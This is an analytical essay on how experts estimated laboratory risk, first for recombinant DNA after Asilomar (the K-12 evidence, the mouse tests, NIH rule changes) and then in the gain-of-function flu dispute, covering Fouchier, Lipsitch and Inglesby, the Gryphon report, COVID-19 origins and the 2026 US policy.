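K-12 came from a patient at Stanford in the 1920s and had lived in laboratories ever since. Doctors who studied infections were much less worried about it than molecular biologists were, because they knew how much a bacterium has to do to make someone ill. It must survive the stomach, find a place among the bacteria already in the gut, resist the body's defences and do some damage. The Harvard Crimson's *Darwin Pasteur and the Andromeda Strain* made part of this argument in February 1977, citing Mechnikov's failed attempt early in the century to replace people's gut bacteria with those in yogurt. K-12 is weaker than the yogurt bacteria, so it would be unlikely to establish itself in someone who swallowed it by accident.

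NIH brought infection specialists together at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977. They heard that K-12 doesn't settle in a healthy human gut, and that it hadn't caused disease even when researchers deliberately gave it genes from disease-causing bacteria. The second finding is stronger evidence, because if accidentally adding one gene could make K-12 dangerous, researchers who chose genes for that purpose should have had some success. The specialists agreed that inserting foreign DNA would not turn K-12 into an organism that spreads disease through a population.

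The field's estimate fell at this point partly because NIH had asked different people. Anderson had been scornful of the alarm since 1974, so he had no high estimate to lower. An outsider comparing a worried meeting in 1975 with a calm one in 1977 might have thought that biologists had changed their minds, when some of the difference came from who was invited. In this case the change was an improvement, since the newcomers knew more about the point at issue. But a field could produce the same fall by inviting only people who were never worried, so a report of a new consensus should distinguish people who changed their minds from people who newly joined the discussion.

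Other findings concerned the inserted genes. In 1977, using recombinant DNA itself, biologists discovered that many animal genes contain stretches that the cell has to cut out before it can make a protein. Bacteria can't cut them out, so a random piece of human DNA in *E. coli* will usually make nothing useful or harmful. This made "shotgun" experiments, in which scientists insert unknown fragments of an animal's DNA, look less dangerous. The finding didn't apply to genes that chemists built without these stretches, and in the same year a Californian team used such a gene to make *E. coli* produce somatostatin, a human hormone.

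Biologists also found signs that genes cross between species in nature, through reactions like those they used in the laboratory. If many of these combinations had already occurred in nature, one made in a laboratory was less likely to be a disaster. This argument is weaker than the evidence on K-12, because nobody knew how often such exchanges happened or which combinations they had produced. A laboratory can also grow billions of copies of a combination that occurs once in nature and then disappears.

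At a workshop held by NIH and the European Molecular Biology Organization in Ascot, England, in January 1978, virologists concluded that cloning a virus's DNA in the bacterium E. coli K-12 was generally no more dangerous than working with the virus itself, and probably less so. A virus relies on its coat to get into the right cells, so a piece of its DNA inside a weak bacterium has no easy way in. The virologists based their conclusion mainly on general knowledge of viruses, and two NIH scientists wanted to test it in mice.

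### The mouse experiments

Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin chose polyoma, a virus that infects mice so easily that a tiny dose leaves antibodies in their blood. They planned to put all of its DNA into K-12 bacteria, give the bacteria to mice by mouth or injection, and look for antibodies. If bacteria could deliver any virus to an animal, a test with polyoma ought to detect it.

The team published the main results in *Science* in March 1979. Bacteria carrying a single copy of the polyoma DNA infected no mice by either route. But the team also used a virus that infects bacteria to carry two copies joined end to end, and when they injected this material, some mice became infected. Splicing polyoma's circular DNA into another piece of DNA breaks the circle. Two copies in a row can still cause infection because they contain one complete viral sequence across the join, which a mouse cell can cut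 out.

The infection was inefficient, and the team's tests of bare viral DNA help to explain why. Israel, Chan and colleagues (1979) found in *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters* that injected polyoma DNA without its coat was 10,000 to 100,000 times less infectious in mice than the whole virus. The typical infective dose of the injected DNA was between a ten-thousandth and a thousandth of a microgram. When they fed mice microgram quantities, at least 1,000 times as much, none became infected. This was reassuring about the most likely kind of accident, because a laboratory worker is much more likely to swallow bacteria than to inject them.

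A negative result in mice does not rule out all danger. Even if the true infection rate were about 3%, all 100 mice in an experiment would stay healthy about one time in twenty (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). Polyoma's extreme infectiousness made up for much of this uncertainty, because a 3% rate for polyoma would suggest a far lower rate for most other viruses.

Later in 1979 Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon argued in *Nature* that recent experiments had not assessed all the risks. They had a point, because the mouse experiments tested only whether bacteria could pass on polyoma virus. Many critics were worried about what the bacteria themselves might make. For example, a submission in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research* (1977) warned of *E. coli* "churning out insulin in our guts".

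The best reply to the insulin worry was that K-12 doesn't stay in the gut for long and that the gut digests insulin, which is why diabetics inject it. This reply is specific to insulin and K-12, so biologists would need a new argument for a protein that survives digestion or a hardier bacterium. Rosenberg and Simon were right that the experiments hadn't covered every danger, but they had a weaker case for keeping strict rules on all the ordinary K-12 work, where several kinds of evidence supported a lower estimate of the danger.

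### Thirty months to change the rules

Fredrickson, in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, says it was clear within six months that the 1976 guidelines needed revision, but revising them took another two years. NIH had promised frequent revisions but had set no procedure for making them, and its staff lacked the power to make even small changes. The scientists had wanted NIH to make decisions centrally so that local committees could not second-guess them, and they then had to wait for NIH to approve every change to an experiment.

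NIH's safety committee began a rewrite in January 1977 and presented it in September. By then opponents were contesting procedure as well as science. Friends of the Earth sued in May 1977 to stop all recombinant research, arguing that NIH had not properly studied its environmental effects. A second suit, *Mack v. Califano*, tried to block the Rowe-Martin experiment. It ran for ten months before the court found for the government in March 1978.

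The people behind the second suit had a reasonable concern. If a danger is unknown, the experiment that measures it may be dangerous too, and people living near the laboratory will bear some of the risk without having agreed to it. But if nobody may run the experiment, it can't raise or lower the original guess. The sensible compromise is to run it under the strictest precautions available, as NIH planned to do in its P4 laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland.

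Meanwhile, Congress was considering at least a dozen bills, some with heavy penalties. NIH held a two-day hearing in December 1977 and more meetings on viruses and plant diseases. In July 1978 it published a new proposal, which filled 136 pages of the *Federal Register*, the US government's official journal, and mailed it to more than 2,500 people. After 170 replies, another hearing and a review by government lawyers, the revised rules took effect on 2 January 1979. Fredrickson thought that the last round added only a few weeks and that no critic could now say NIH had failed to consult the public.

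The new rules lowered the containment required for most experiments and exempted some entirely. They also expanded the safety committee to 25 voting members, at least six of them from fields such as law, public health and the environment, and required each university's own committee to include two outsiders.

The important change for later revisions was a procedure that let anyone propose an amendment. NIH had to publish the proposal at least 30 days before an open meeting, where the committee would discuss it and vote. An official would then publish a decision. Fredrickson notes that this process allowed for the "eventual elimination" of the rules once nobody needed them. After struggling for two years to make one revision, the field now made one about every three months. Rowe himself, with the biologist Allan Campbell, proposed what Wright (1994), in *Molecular Politics*, calls the first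 move towards dismantling the controls.

Nearly all the changes that Talbot lists up to 1982 relaxed the rules, by adding exemptions, lowering containment or requiring less approval in advance, although this procedure could in principle have tightened them as easily. The sequence of rules alone doesn't show whether this long run of small reductions was honest or came from a cautious committee that had already concluded that the danger was small and preferred to admit it in stages.

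The elimination clause had less effect than its wording suggests. An institution that has a way to close may still take on new work. In 1991 Fredrickson still found elements of the Asilomar agreement in the guidelines, and the committee had moved on to considering proposals to put recombinant genes into patients.

### Scoring the danger in Britain

The Americans had written a long code that assigned containment to each class of experiment. The British began with a few minimum rules and judged cases as they came up. In 1977 and 1978 they developed a scoring scheme from a proposal by Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist who had helped to organise Asilomar. In the established scheme, as Cottam describes it in *Risk Assessment and Control in Biotechnology*, a scientist scored an experiment on access (how likely the organism is to colonise the body), expression (how active the inserted gene will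 be) and damage (how much harm the gene's product could do). Multiplying the three scores determined the containment level.

Suppose a scientist wants to put a human hormone gene into K-12. The scores below are invented, and so is the rule that an experiment needs only the lowest level of containment if its scores multiply to 10⁻¹⁵ or less, and the next level up if they multiply to 10⁻¹².

| What the scientist knows | Access | Expression | Damage | Product |
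|---|---|---|---|---|
| First guess | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻¹² |
| K-12 hardly ever colonises the gut | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻¹⁵ |
| The bacteria also make the hormone efficiently | 10⁻⁹ | 1 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻¹² |

The second row reflects news like that from Falmouth, which would move the experiment down a level. The third row adds a finding like the somatostatin result, which moves it back up. Someone who knew only the American rules would have struggled to say how these two 1977 findings offset each other. The British scheme made a reduction much easier to check, because each finding changed one score, and anyone who disagreed could say which score they would change and by how much.

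Multiplying the scores is valid only if they don't depend on one another. Brown's group at Asilomar had already described a case in which they would, when the inserted gene helps the bacterium to live somewhere new. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of this, and that the bacterium would then certainly colonise the person. The average access score is now about 10⁻⁴ instead of 10⁻⁹. This one unlikely possibility raises the product in the last row from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁷, which is 100,000 times the risk shown in the table. The failed attempts to make K-12 virulent mattered so much because they were evidence about this possibility. Without them, the tiny products would have been little reason to believe that the risk was low.

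The scores were also mostly judgements. Cottam says that good quantitative data on the risks from biological agents were lacking. The scheme was best at ranking experiments, and a figure of 10⁻¹² was not a measured chance of harm.

### Berg's drafts and his letter

In September 1977, within three months of the Falmouth meeting, Berg was considering a public reversal. He sent four drafts of a joint statement to Daniel Nathans, who had also signed the 1974 letter (Berg 1977). Norton Zinder, another signer, wanted to wait until the controversy had died down. Berg disagreed but wasn't sure. He had just heard that Senator Edward Kennedy was withdrawing his bill to regulate the research. If the National Academy of Sciences also opposed a law, Berg wrote, the matter might end there and "our public statement would be unnecessary."

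Berg treated the statement as a way to stop legislation, and was ready to drop it if the legislation went away. But if the signers had frightened the public about something they now thought was safe, they had a reason to say so whether or not Congress was about to act. An outsider who learned of the correspondence would reasonably give the statement less weight, though Berg may have believed every word, and busy people do tend to write open letters only when something is at stake.

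Berg's wording also became more confident between drafts. His *Draft of letter on recombinant DNA legislation* (1977) calls the initial concern about spreading new genes "premature, and probably, unwarranted". In it, Berg acknowledged that scientists needed more experiments on how long altered organisms survive and how often species exchange genes in nature. A later, undated draft with the same title calls the signers' earlier apprehensions "exaggerated and unwarranted" and no longer mentions the need for more experiments.

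The later draft is undated but probably from early 1978. On 14 February that year Nathans (1978) sent Berg comments on a "proposed letter", and the passages he commented on all appear in the draft. He questioned a phrase about radically changed views of gene function, asked whether anyone had really isolated the somatostatin gene, and suggested leaving out a reference to public anxiety. Ascot had just taken place, but the court had not yet ruled on the mouse experiment, so the signers were becoming more confident while the experiment was still held up. There is no evidence that they ever issued the letter. The archive lists it only as a draft, and people who quote it as the biologists' public retraction seem to be mistaken.

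Berg reversed his position in a letter of 5 January 1979 to Senator Harrison Schmitt, who had asked his opinion of a plan for new legislation. Berg (1979) wrote that four years of data, discussions and experience had convinced him that "our earlier concerns are no longer warranted." He now thought that society had more to fear from government interference in research than from recombinant DNA, but he added that scientists should stay alert for surprises.

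Berg's change of mind was smaller than it sounds. He reminded Schmitt that the signers of the 1974 letter had never been convinced that a disaster was coming. They had thought someone should look into the danger before the work spread. The newspapers turned this into a prediction of catastrophe, and that prediction looked foolish by 1979. Because the signers had never put a number on the danger, they could not easily show how their view had differed from the newspapers' version.

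### Whose interests?

Critics had suspected the biologists' motives from the start. *Time* quoted one opponent as saying that this was probably the first time "the incendiaries formed their own fire brigade." Park and Thacher (1977) argued in *Dealing With Experts* that researchers stood to gain from the work in ways the public did not. Their article appeared in *Science for the People*, the magazine of a group of radical scientists. Members of the group had sent an open letter to the Asilomar meeting saying that molecular biologists could not regulate themselves wisely alone, but the meeting never formally discussed it.

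The historian Susan Wright made the fullest case that the controversy ended because governments, companies and scientists wanted it to. In *Molecular Politics in a Global Economy*, Wright (2016) states that people settled the matter "not through the resolution of technical problems" but by exerting their interests. Her best example is Falmouth, where specialists agreed that K-12 would not become an *epidemic* pathogen. Talbot, an NIH official, later summarised them as saying that it could not become a pathogen at all. Omitting "epidemic" changed the claim, because a bacterium that cannot cause an epidemic could still, for example, harm one laboratory worker.

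The public also heard the good news before the evidence was available. Sherwood Gorbach, who edited the Falmouth papers, wrote to Fredrickson about the meeting on 14 July 1977. Ten days later the *New York Times* ran a piece called "No Sci-Fi Nightmare after All". The papers themselves came out in 1978, so for months almost nobody outside the meeting could check whether they supported Gorbach's summary.

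There was also a lot of money at stake. Historians who returned to Asilomar for its fiftieth anniversary in 2025 have drawn attention to Stanford's patent on the basic technique, which the university applied for in November 1974, during the pause. Berg knew Stanford was seeking the patent when he was organising the conference. Herbert Boyer, another signer of the 1974 letter, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976.

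But the patent is also a problem for Wright's explanation. The commercial interest already existed when the biologists stopped their own experiments and accepted strict rules, so it can't by itself explain why they later became less worried. She could answer that the interest was much larger by 1978, when companies were at work and Congress was threatening to act. That is true, and it probably explains why the biologists hurried and why their language hardened, but not why K-12 failed to cause disease when people tried to make it do so. Her explanation also fits Anderson poorly, because he was sceptical of the danger before the large commercial interests arrived.

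Interests probably determined which dangers researchers studied first and how prominently people announced the results. The evidence about K-12 would have justified looser rules for most K-12 experiments even if no one had stood to profit. Wright's argument is much stronger for the later exemptions, in which officials extended a well-supported conclusion about one weak bacterium to other organisms and larger quantities.

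Judged only by his interests, Berg's warning in 1974 deserved more trust than his reassurance in 1979, because the warning meant giving up experiments and the reassurance helped him get them back. A listener in 1979 would have done better to ask Anderson or read the mouse results than to rely on Berg's change of mind.

### What the safety record can prove

By 1983, Talbot could report that scientists in thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant clones over ten years, without anyone demonstrating a hazard. Nobody since has traced an epidemic to the K-12 experiments that people debated at Asilomar. (The modern dispute over enhanced pathogens concerns very different work, with organisms that already cause disease.)

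This record is strong evidence against common dangers. If three million clones had each carried an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a noticeable illness, the chance of seeing no illness would be about 5%, so the average risk per clone was probably lower than one in a million. But even a risk just under one in a million could cause nearly 100 illnesses a year once laboratories were making 100 million clones a year, and the early record could not rule that out. Harms that take decades to appear, such as cancer, might also go unnoticed.

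The clones were also not a fair sample of recombinant DNA experiments. NIH had banned the experiments that looked most dangerous and required other worrying ones to be done behind airtight glass, so most of the millions of clones came from work that people already thought was fairly safe. The record shows that recombinant DNA was safe as biologists used it, but it is weaker evidence of how safe it would have been without rules.

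The safety record is nearly useless for testing estimates of the chance of a single great catastrophe. Suppose that in 1975 one biologist put the chance of a disaster at 10% and another put it at 0.1%. No disaster happened. The first had given this outcome a 90% chance and the second 99.9%, so the likelihood ratio is only 1.11 in favour of the second. Anyone who thought the two equally credible beforehand should now favour the second by 53% to 47%. The feeding tests and the failed attempts to make K-12 virulent were much stronger evidence about the danger than the decades without a disaster.

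Fredrickson thought it unfair to judge Asilomar by what followed, and would have excluded both the absence of disasters and the later medical benefits as evidence. Berg never quite settled on a verdict. In 1979 he called the whole affair "nightmarish and disastrous", but according to the National Library of Medicine, he later credited the technology's success partly to the early caution. Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), an essay for Asilomar's anniversary year, opens with Berg being asked whether he regretted having spoken up, a question he didn't want to answer.

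## Why has the gain-of-function dispute produced no agreed estimate?

In September 2011 the virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that his laboratory in the Netherlands had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread between mammals. H5N1 had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it did not spread easily between people. Fouchier told a reporter that he had made "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", according to Undark's *The Challenges of Calculating a Lab Leak Risk*. By January 2015, Fouchier and two of his critics had each estimated how likely such research was to start a pandemic. Their estimates differed by a factor of about 40 million, and the two sides have still not agreed on a figure.

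Gain-of-function research is any work that gives an organism a new ability or strengthens an existing one. The dispute is only about the small part of this research that could make a pathogen more dangerous to people, for example by helping it spread or resist vaccines. Supporters say these experiments help health authorities prepare for the next pandemic, while critics fear that an infected lab worker could start one.

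### Fourteen years of changing rules

In January 2012, after a public outcry, 39 flu researchers agreed to stop the H5N1 experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* recounts that the researchers defended the work as safe and important even as they paused it. By contrast, the biologists who paused recombinant DNA work in 1974 had been unsure themselves whether it was safe.

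In October 2014, after safety lapses at its own laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for gain-of-function experiments on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. It lifted the pause in December 2017, when the health department adopted a system for reviewing the riskiest proposals, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. Britschgi (2025) reports in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research* that the review panel saw only a handful of experiments and let almost all go ahead unchanged. A 2024 policy was meant to clarify which experiments needed this review, but the second Trump administration suspended it before it took effect.

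In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend what his order called dangerous gain-of-function research until a new policy was ready. The policy was due that September but came out in July 2026. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, explains that the policy bars federal money for work on any biological agent or toxin that "could result in significant negative societal consequences" and that seeks, achieves or substantially risks one of seven outcomes. These include easier spread and resistance to useful drugs.

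Each policy covered a different range of research, but a risk estimate has to specify the harm. The best-known estimates concern flu strains that would both spread well among people and make them very ill. The 2026 policy also covers agents that spread slowly or harm only crops. An official could not use even a perfect estimate from 2014 to judge how dangerous most of the newly banned research is.

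### Two chains of probabilities

Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, and Thomas Inglesby, who worked at a centre for health security, supported the funding pause in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014) and offered a sample calculation. They first estimated the chance that a laboratory worker catches the pathogen. American laboratories that handled closely regulated pathogens had reported four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment. That is about 0.2% a year for each laboratory. They then needed the chance that one infected worker starts an outbreak that nobody can contain. Estimates from different models ranged from 5% to 60%.

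0.2% × 5% = 0.01%

0.2% × 60% = 0.12%

They rounded the result to between 0.01% and 0.1% per laboratory-year, or from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. Past flu pandemics infected 24% to 38% of the world's population, and Lipsitch and Inglesby supposed that the new virus might kill between 1% and 60% of those infected. With 7 billion people alive, that gives between 17 million and 1.6 billion deaths. (The article printed 2 million to 1.4 billion, which its own inputs don't produce.)

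They called the calculation illustrative, and it was rough. Using records from one government institute's laboratories, they got a different infection rate, about 1% a year for each full-time worker. In a laboratory with ten such workers, that rate would make the risk of a pandemic about 50 times higher than their first figure.

In January 2015, Fouchier replied in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* that these estimates ignored the precautions in his laboratory. None of the recorded infections involved a virus, so he started from fewer than one infection in 70,000 worker-years. He divided this rate by ten to account for his laboratory's airtight cabinets, trained staff and other protections. He then lowered it further by assuming that vaccination was 65% effective and prompt antiviral drugs were 80% effective.

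1/70,000 × 0.1 × 0.35 × 0.2 = 1 in 10 million per worker per year

Ten people had access to the laboratory, so he expected less than one infection in a million years. He also thought that an infected worker was much less likely to pass the virus on. Someone vaccinated and treated might give off a hundredth as much virus, quarantine would cut contact with other people about a hundredfold, and a virus adapted to another animal would spread at most half as well in humans. Applied to the 60% figure, these reductions give:

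60% × 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/2 = 0.003%

Fouchier's highest estimate of the risk, one in a million multiplied by 0.003%, is one escape with onward spread in 33 billion years. His lowest is one in 400 billion years. He called the risk "negligible" and pointed out that the Earth is only 5 billion years old.

The table shows how the gap of about 40 million arises and gives the objections in Lipsitch and Inglesby's *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, which appeared the same day.

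| Fouchier's change | Lowers the risk by a factor of | Lipsitch and Inglesby's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Counts only viral infections, and counts workers instead of laboratories | 14 | Nothing shows that virus laboratories have fewer accidents |
| Extra safety features and training | 10 | The number is arbitrary |
| Vaccinated staff | 3 | The infection record already reflects much of this |
| Antiviral drugs after exposure | 5 | The infection record already reflects much of this |
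| Infected worker gives off less virus | 100 | Probably 5 to 8, if anyone notices the infection |
| Quarantine | 100 | No data, and it fails if nobody notices the infection |
| Virus spreads less well in people | 2 | Contradicts earlier claims about the virus |

### Which numbers carry the gap

Three round numbers, 10, 100 and 100, account for a factor of 100,000. Fouchier had reasons for them. For example, a person normally has about 100 contacts in five days, while a quarantined worker would meet one partner or nobody. But he conceded that nobody knew exactly how well individual safety measures work. He considered his values conservative, while his critics thought they were too optimistic.

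More seriously, he multiplied the factors as if they were independent. Suppose one infection in ten goes unnoticed. Nobody would quarantine that worker or give them drugs, so both protections would fail together. Leaving aside the vaccine, the two factors of 100 would then reduce the average risk of spread by a factor of about 10, not 10,000, because nearly all the remaining risk would come from unnoticed infections. The British scores for recombinant DNA had the same weakness. Lipsitch and Inglesby cited a review that found no direct cause for most laboratory infections, which suggests that workers often don't notice the mistake that infects them.

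Fouchier's treatment of the infection record is also too favourable. As with the millions of harmless recombinant clones, the true rate could be as high as about 3/*N* after *N* years without an event. With no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years, the rate could therefore be up to 0.15% a year, just below his critics' 0.2%. The 2,044 years also include laboratories at other containment levels, so the upper limit for level 3 is higher. Fouchier acknowledged the second problem but kept the figure.

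Lipsitch and Inglesby added that anyone who calculates a tiny probability should consider the chance that the calculation is wrong. If there were one chance in 1,000 that Fouchier's reasoning was mistaken and his critics' lowest figure was right, that alone would make the risk 1 in 10 million a year, more than 3,000 times his highest figure. To defend his figure of 33 billion years, he would need to be far more than 99.9% sure of his model, which is more confidence than people usually have.

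But the critics' figure can't be right for Fouchier's laboratory either, unless its extra precautions achieve nothing. Lipsitch and Inglesby had listed better containment, vaccines and drugs as reasons why their estimate might be too high. They agreed that an assessment should take some account of these precautions, but left the amount to impartial assessors. When another critic joined in later that year, Fouchier (2015), in *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time"*, fairly complained that this critic, too, had not justified how to adjust the numbers for safety measures. Neither side proposed anything like a factor of 10 for the building and staff and another 10 for drugs and quarantine, which would give an estimate between 1 in a million and 1 in 100,000 a year.

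They also disagreed about what the virus would do in people. Fouchier now thought it would probably not spread efficiently among humans. His critics asked what had changed since 2011, when he called it one of the most dangerous viruses anyone could make, and suspected that he wanted to make the experiments look safer. They also argued that if viruses that spread between laboratory animals usually don't spread well between people, the experiments are less dangerous but also less useful for predicting pandemics. If only a quarter of such viruses were dangerous to humans, the risk would fall to a quarter, but health officials who relied on the results would target a virus that wasn't dangerous to humans three times out of four. Fouchier answered that animal experiments still teach biologists about the fundamentals, provided they validate the results before applying them to people.

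### What Gryphon Scientific measured

Lipsitch and Inglesby had asked for a rigorous assessment by people with no clear stake in the outcome. The government hired Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, which produced a 1,021-page report. Gryphon's leader, Rocco Casagrande, presented the results in January 2016 to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government. According to the minutes (NSABB, 2016), Gryphon mainly compared the risk of working with an altered pathogen to that of working with a natural one.

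This avoided the worst gaps in the data. If an alteration makes an accident ten times as likely to cause a pandemic, the risk rises tenfold whether the original chance was one in a thousand or one in a billion. Gryphon could therefore rank experiments without knowing how often laboratory workers become infected. It found that a flu virus that spread as well as a pandemic strain and killed at least 5% of patients would pose more risk of a global pandemic than any natural strain yet identified. But a ratio can't settle the dispute between Fouchier and his critics, which was about the absolute probability.

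Gryphon did include some absolute estimates. It found no recorded infections in about 100 flu laboratories over 20 years, but assumed that three had gone unreported. Even a complete record with no infections in those 2,000 laboratory-years would be consistent with an underlying rate of up to about three infections over the same period. According to Undark, the final report estimated that American influenza and coronavirus laboratories would together have one accidental infection every 3 to 8.5 years, each with about a 1 in 250 chance of leading to a pandemic. Those figures imply one pandemic every 750 to 2,100 years. Casagrande told the board that the absolute estimates were the weakest part of the assessment and shouldn't be the basis for policy.

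Lynn Klotz, a biochemist at an arms-control centre who opposed the experiments, made his own estimate in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report* (2015). He took three infections in 2,000 laboratory-years, multiplied by 0.03 for stricter containment and by 0.004 for the chance that an infection would start a pandemic, and got 1 in 5.6 million per laboratory-year. This is at least 500 times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate and about 6,000 times higher than Fouchier's highest figure. Klotz then assumed that a pandemic would kill 90 million people, which made the expected toll about 16 deaths a year for each laboratory. He wrote that no ethics board would approve a study with that expected toll. A supporter could cite the same calculation as one pandemic per laboratory every 5.6 million years and call the work safe. So agreement on the probability would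 not have ended the dispute over whether to do the research.

At the meeting, Inglesby objected that the stated benefits mainly reflected the opinions of people who favoured the research. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, said that the analysis wrongly assumed American safety standards around the world. Fouchier said that it ignored the extra precautions in laboratories like his, and that the absolute risk was still hypothetical because nobody had recorded an infection with the relevant viruses. Casagrande later told Undark that he wondered whether two pages would have worked better than such a long report, since "we wrote the Bible" and readers could take from it whatever suited their case. Baruch Fischhoff, a risk analyst who had advised on the process, thought the team had done a conscientious job but called the result "essentially unauditable".

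### Two camps with public positions

Scientists had taken sides before Gryphon started. In July 2014 the Cambridge Working Group, whose members included Lipsitch and Inglesby, called on researchers to curtail the creation of new potential pandemic pathogens until someone had assessed the risks and benefits objectively and quantitatively. It suggested a modern version of the Asilomar process. Scientists for Science, which Fouchier supported, replied the same month that laboratories could study dangerous pathogens safely. Its members argued that benefits often arrive late and unexpectedly, which makes them hard to weigh against risks, and that this research, unlike recombinant DNA in 1975, was already extensively regulated. Neither group gave a probability of a pandemic or named a result that would change its members' minds.

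After that, a new estimate from either camp could persuade few people outside it. Fouchier disclosed that the European Union and NIH funded his work on these viruses, and he held a related patent. Lipsitch and Inglesby had no experiments to protect, but in the same article where they asked for an impartial assessment, they called the balance of risks and benefits "evidently unfavorable" for work that helps bird flu to spread. Neither estimate went against the interests or stated views of those who made it, as it would have if Fouchier had raised his by a factor of 1,000 or Lipsitch had lowered his.

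Neutral assessors were also scarce. NIH paid for much of the research, and one NSABB member acknowledged at the January meeting that this gave the agency a vested interest. Gryphon tried to interview scientists who used only safer methods, but few responded.

### Missing accidents and an impossible experiment

Two of Gryphon's authors wrote in 2017 that the United States had no standard system for tracking accidents or near misses in high-containment laboratories. Klotz needed a freedom-of-information request to get nearly 200 incident reports from NIH. Most of those accidents infected nobody, but several workers later tested positive for tuberculosis or other diseases. Flu infections are especially easy to miss, since a worker with a mild fever may reasonably think she caught it from her children. Reporting a possible laboratory infection would also mean a lot of paperwork for an illness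 likely to pass in a few days.

Undark reported that SARS viruses had escaped from laboratories at least five times in about 20 years. That makes Fouchier's figure of one in 33 billion years, which he offered only for his own laboratory, hard to believe for laboratories in general. But estimating a rate from these escapes also requires knowing how many laboratories were doing similar work, and for how long.

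Biologists in the 1970s could also test one of their fears by feeding altered bacteria to mice. The decisive question about an enhanced flu virus is whether it would spread among people, and no ethical experiment can answer that. Animal tests leave the question open, which both sides acknowledge when it helps their case. So neither side had an experimental result, like the one from the mice, that gave it a respectable reason to revise its estimate.

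### How COVID-19 changed the argument

The Covid-19 pandemic might have supplied the missing evidence, but investigators have not agreed on where it came from. In June 2025 the World Health Organization's advisory group on the origins of new pathogens concluded that most of the available evidence pointed to spread from animals. It could not rule out a laboratory accident, because China had not provided information the group had requested. American intelligence agencies have also disagreed. In 2023 four agencies and the National Intelligence Council favoured natural exposure with low confidence, while the FBI favoured a laboratory origin with moderate confidence and the Energy Department did so with low confidence. The CIA, previously undecided, came to favour a laboratory origin in January 2025, also with low confidence. The White House has since presented a laboratory leak as the true origin.

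Even a firm answer about the virus's origin would do less to settle the gain-of-function estimates than people on either side tend to assume. If a laboratory leaked a virus that it had collected from nature and never altered, that would be strong evidence about accidents in general, but would not show that altering viruses adds to the danger. A leak of an enhanced virus would bear directly on that question, though Fouchier could still say that his figure applied only to laboratories with precautions like his. A natural origin would not show that either side was right, because even if the risk were 0.1% per laboratory-year, the high end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range, there would still be a 90% chance of no pandemic in 100 laboratory-years.

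The dispute over COVID-19's origin had a larger effect on how people interpreted each other. *The American Academy of Microbiology discusses gain-of-function research of concern* states that the earlier controversy "was never resolved" and that COVID-19 reignited it. A virologist who raised her estimate of laboratory risk seemed to be conceding that colleagues might have caused millions of deaths, and one who lowered it seemed to be covering up for them. Britschgi notes that the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and the NIH director, Jay Bhattacharya, had both asserted that gain-of-function research created the virus. They then helped oversee the new rules.

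### Two readings of the 2026 policy

One reading is that the new U.S. policy finally made the rules strict enough for the risk. Bhattacharya (2026), in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, called it the first explicit prohibition on research that could endanger American lives. Under the earlier policies, the agencies that funded experiments also decided which ones needed a closer look. The new policy creates a single independent review board. Inglesby and Lipsitch (2020), in *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*, had asked for a more open review process before COVID-19 was a political issue. Gryphon's comparison had also already identified some alterations that would be worse than anything in nature. On this view, the government did not need a precise probability, because even a small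 one is too high when millions could die.

The other reading is that politics outweighed the evidence. Neither Bhattacharya's statement nor the notice in NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gives a probability of any harm or cites a new measurement of risk. A Chinese report, 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), says that about half of the 40 projects NIH suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. It also reports that the immunologist Gigi Gronvall expects the policy to discourage infectious-disease research in general. Even Lipsitch, who had wanted stricter oversight for over a decade, thought the policy could prove too lax or too strict, depending on how officials apply it.

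Both readings can be partly true. The case for restricting the most dangerous flu experiments was already respectable in 2014, and it did not depend on COVID-19 having come from a laboratory. The case for extending the restrictions to so many other pathogens is much weaker. A ban is also poor evidence of what anyone believes about the risk, just as the relaxed rules on recombinant DNA were, so the 2026 policy should not be taken to show that the scientists who study these viruses have raised their estimates.

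### Data that would narrow the range

Lipsitch and Inglesby asked the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention to publish accidents by containment level, so that analysts could divide level 3 infections by level 3 laboratory-years. They also wanted open accident reports from each laboratory that does this work. Regular blood tests of staff could reveal infections that nobody noticed. These steps would cost less than another thousand-page assessment, and they could raise or lower the estimate.

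Counting infections will not be enough, though. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 per laboratory-year, observers would need about 30,000 laboratory-years without an infection. Gryphon thought that about 40 American groups did or could do such work, so they would need about 750 years. Testing Fouchier's figure of one in a million would take them about 75,000 years.

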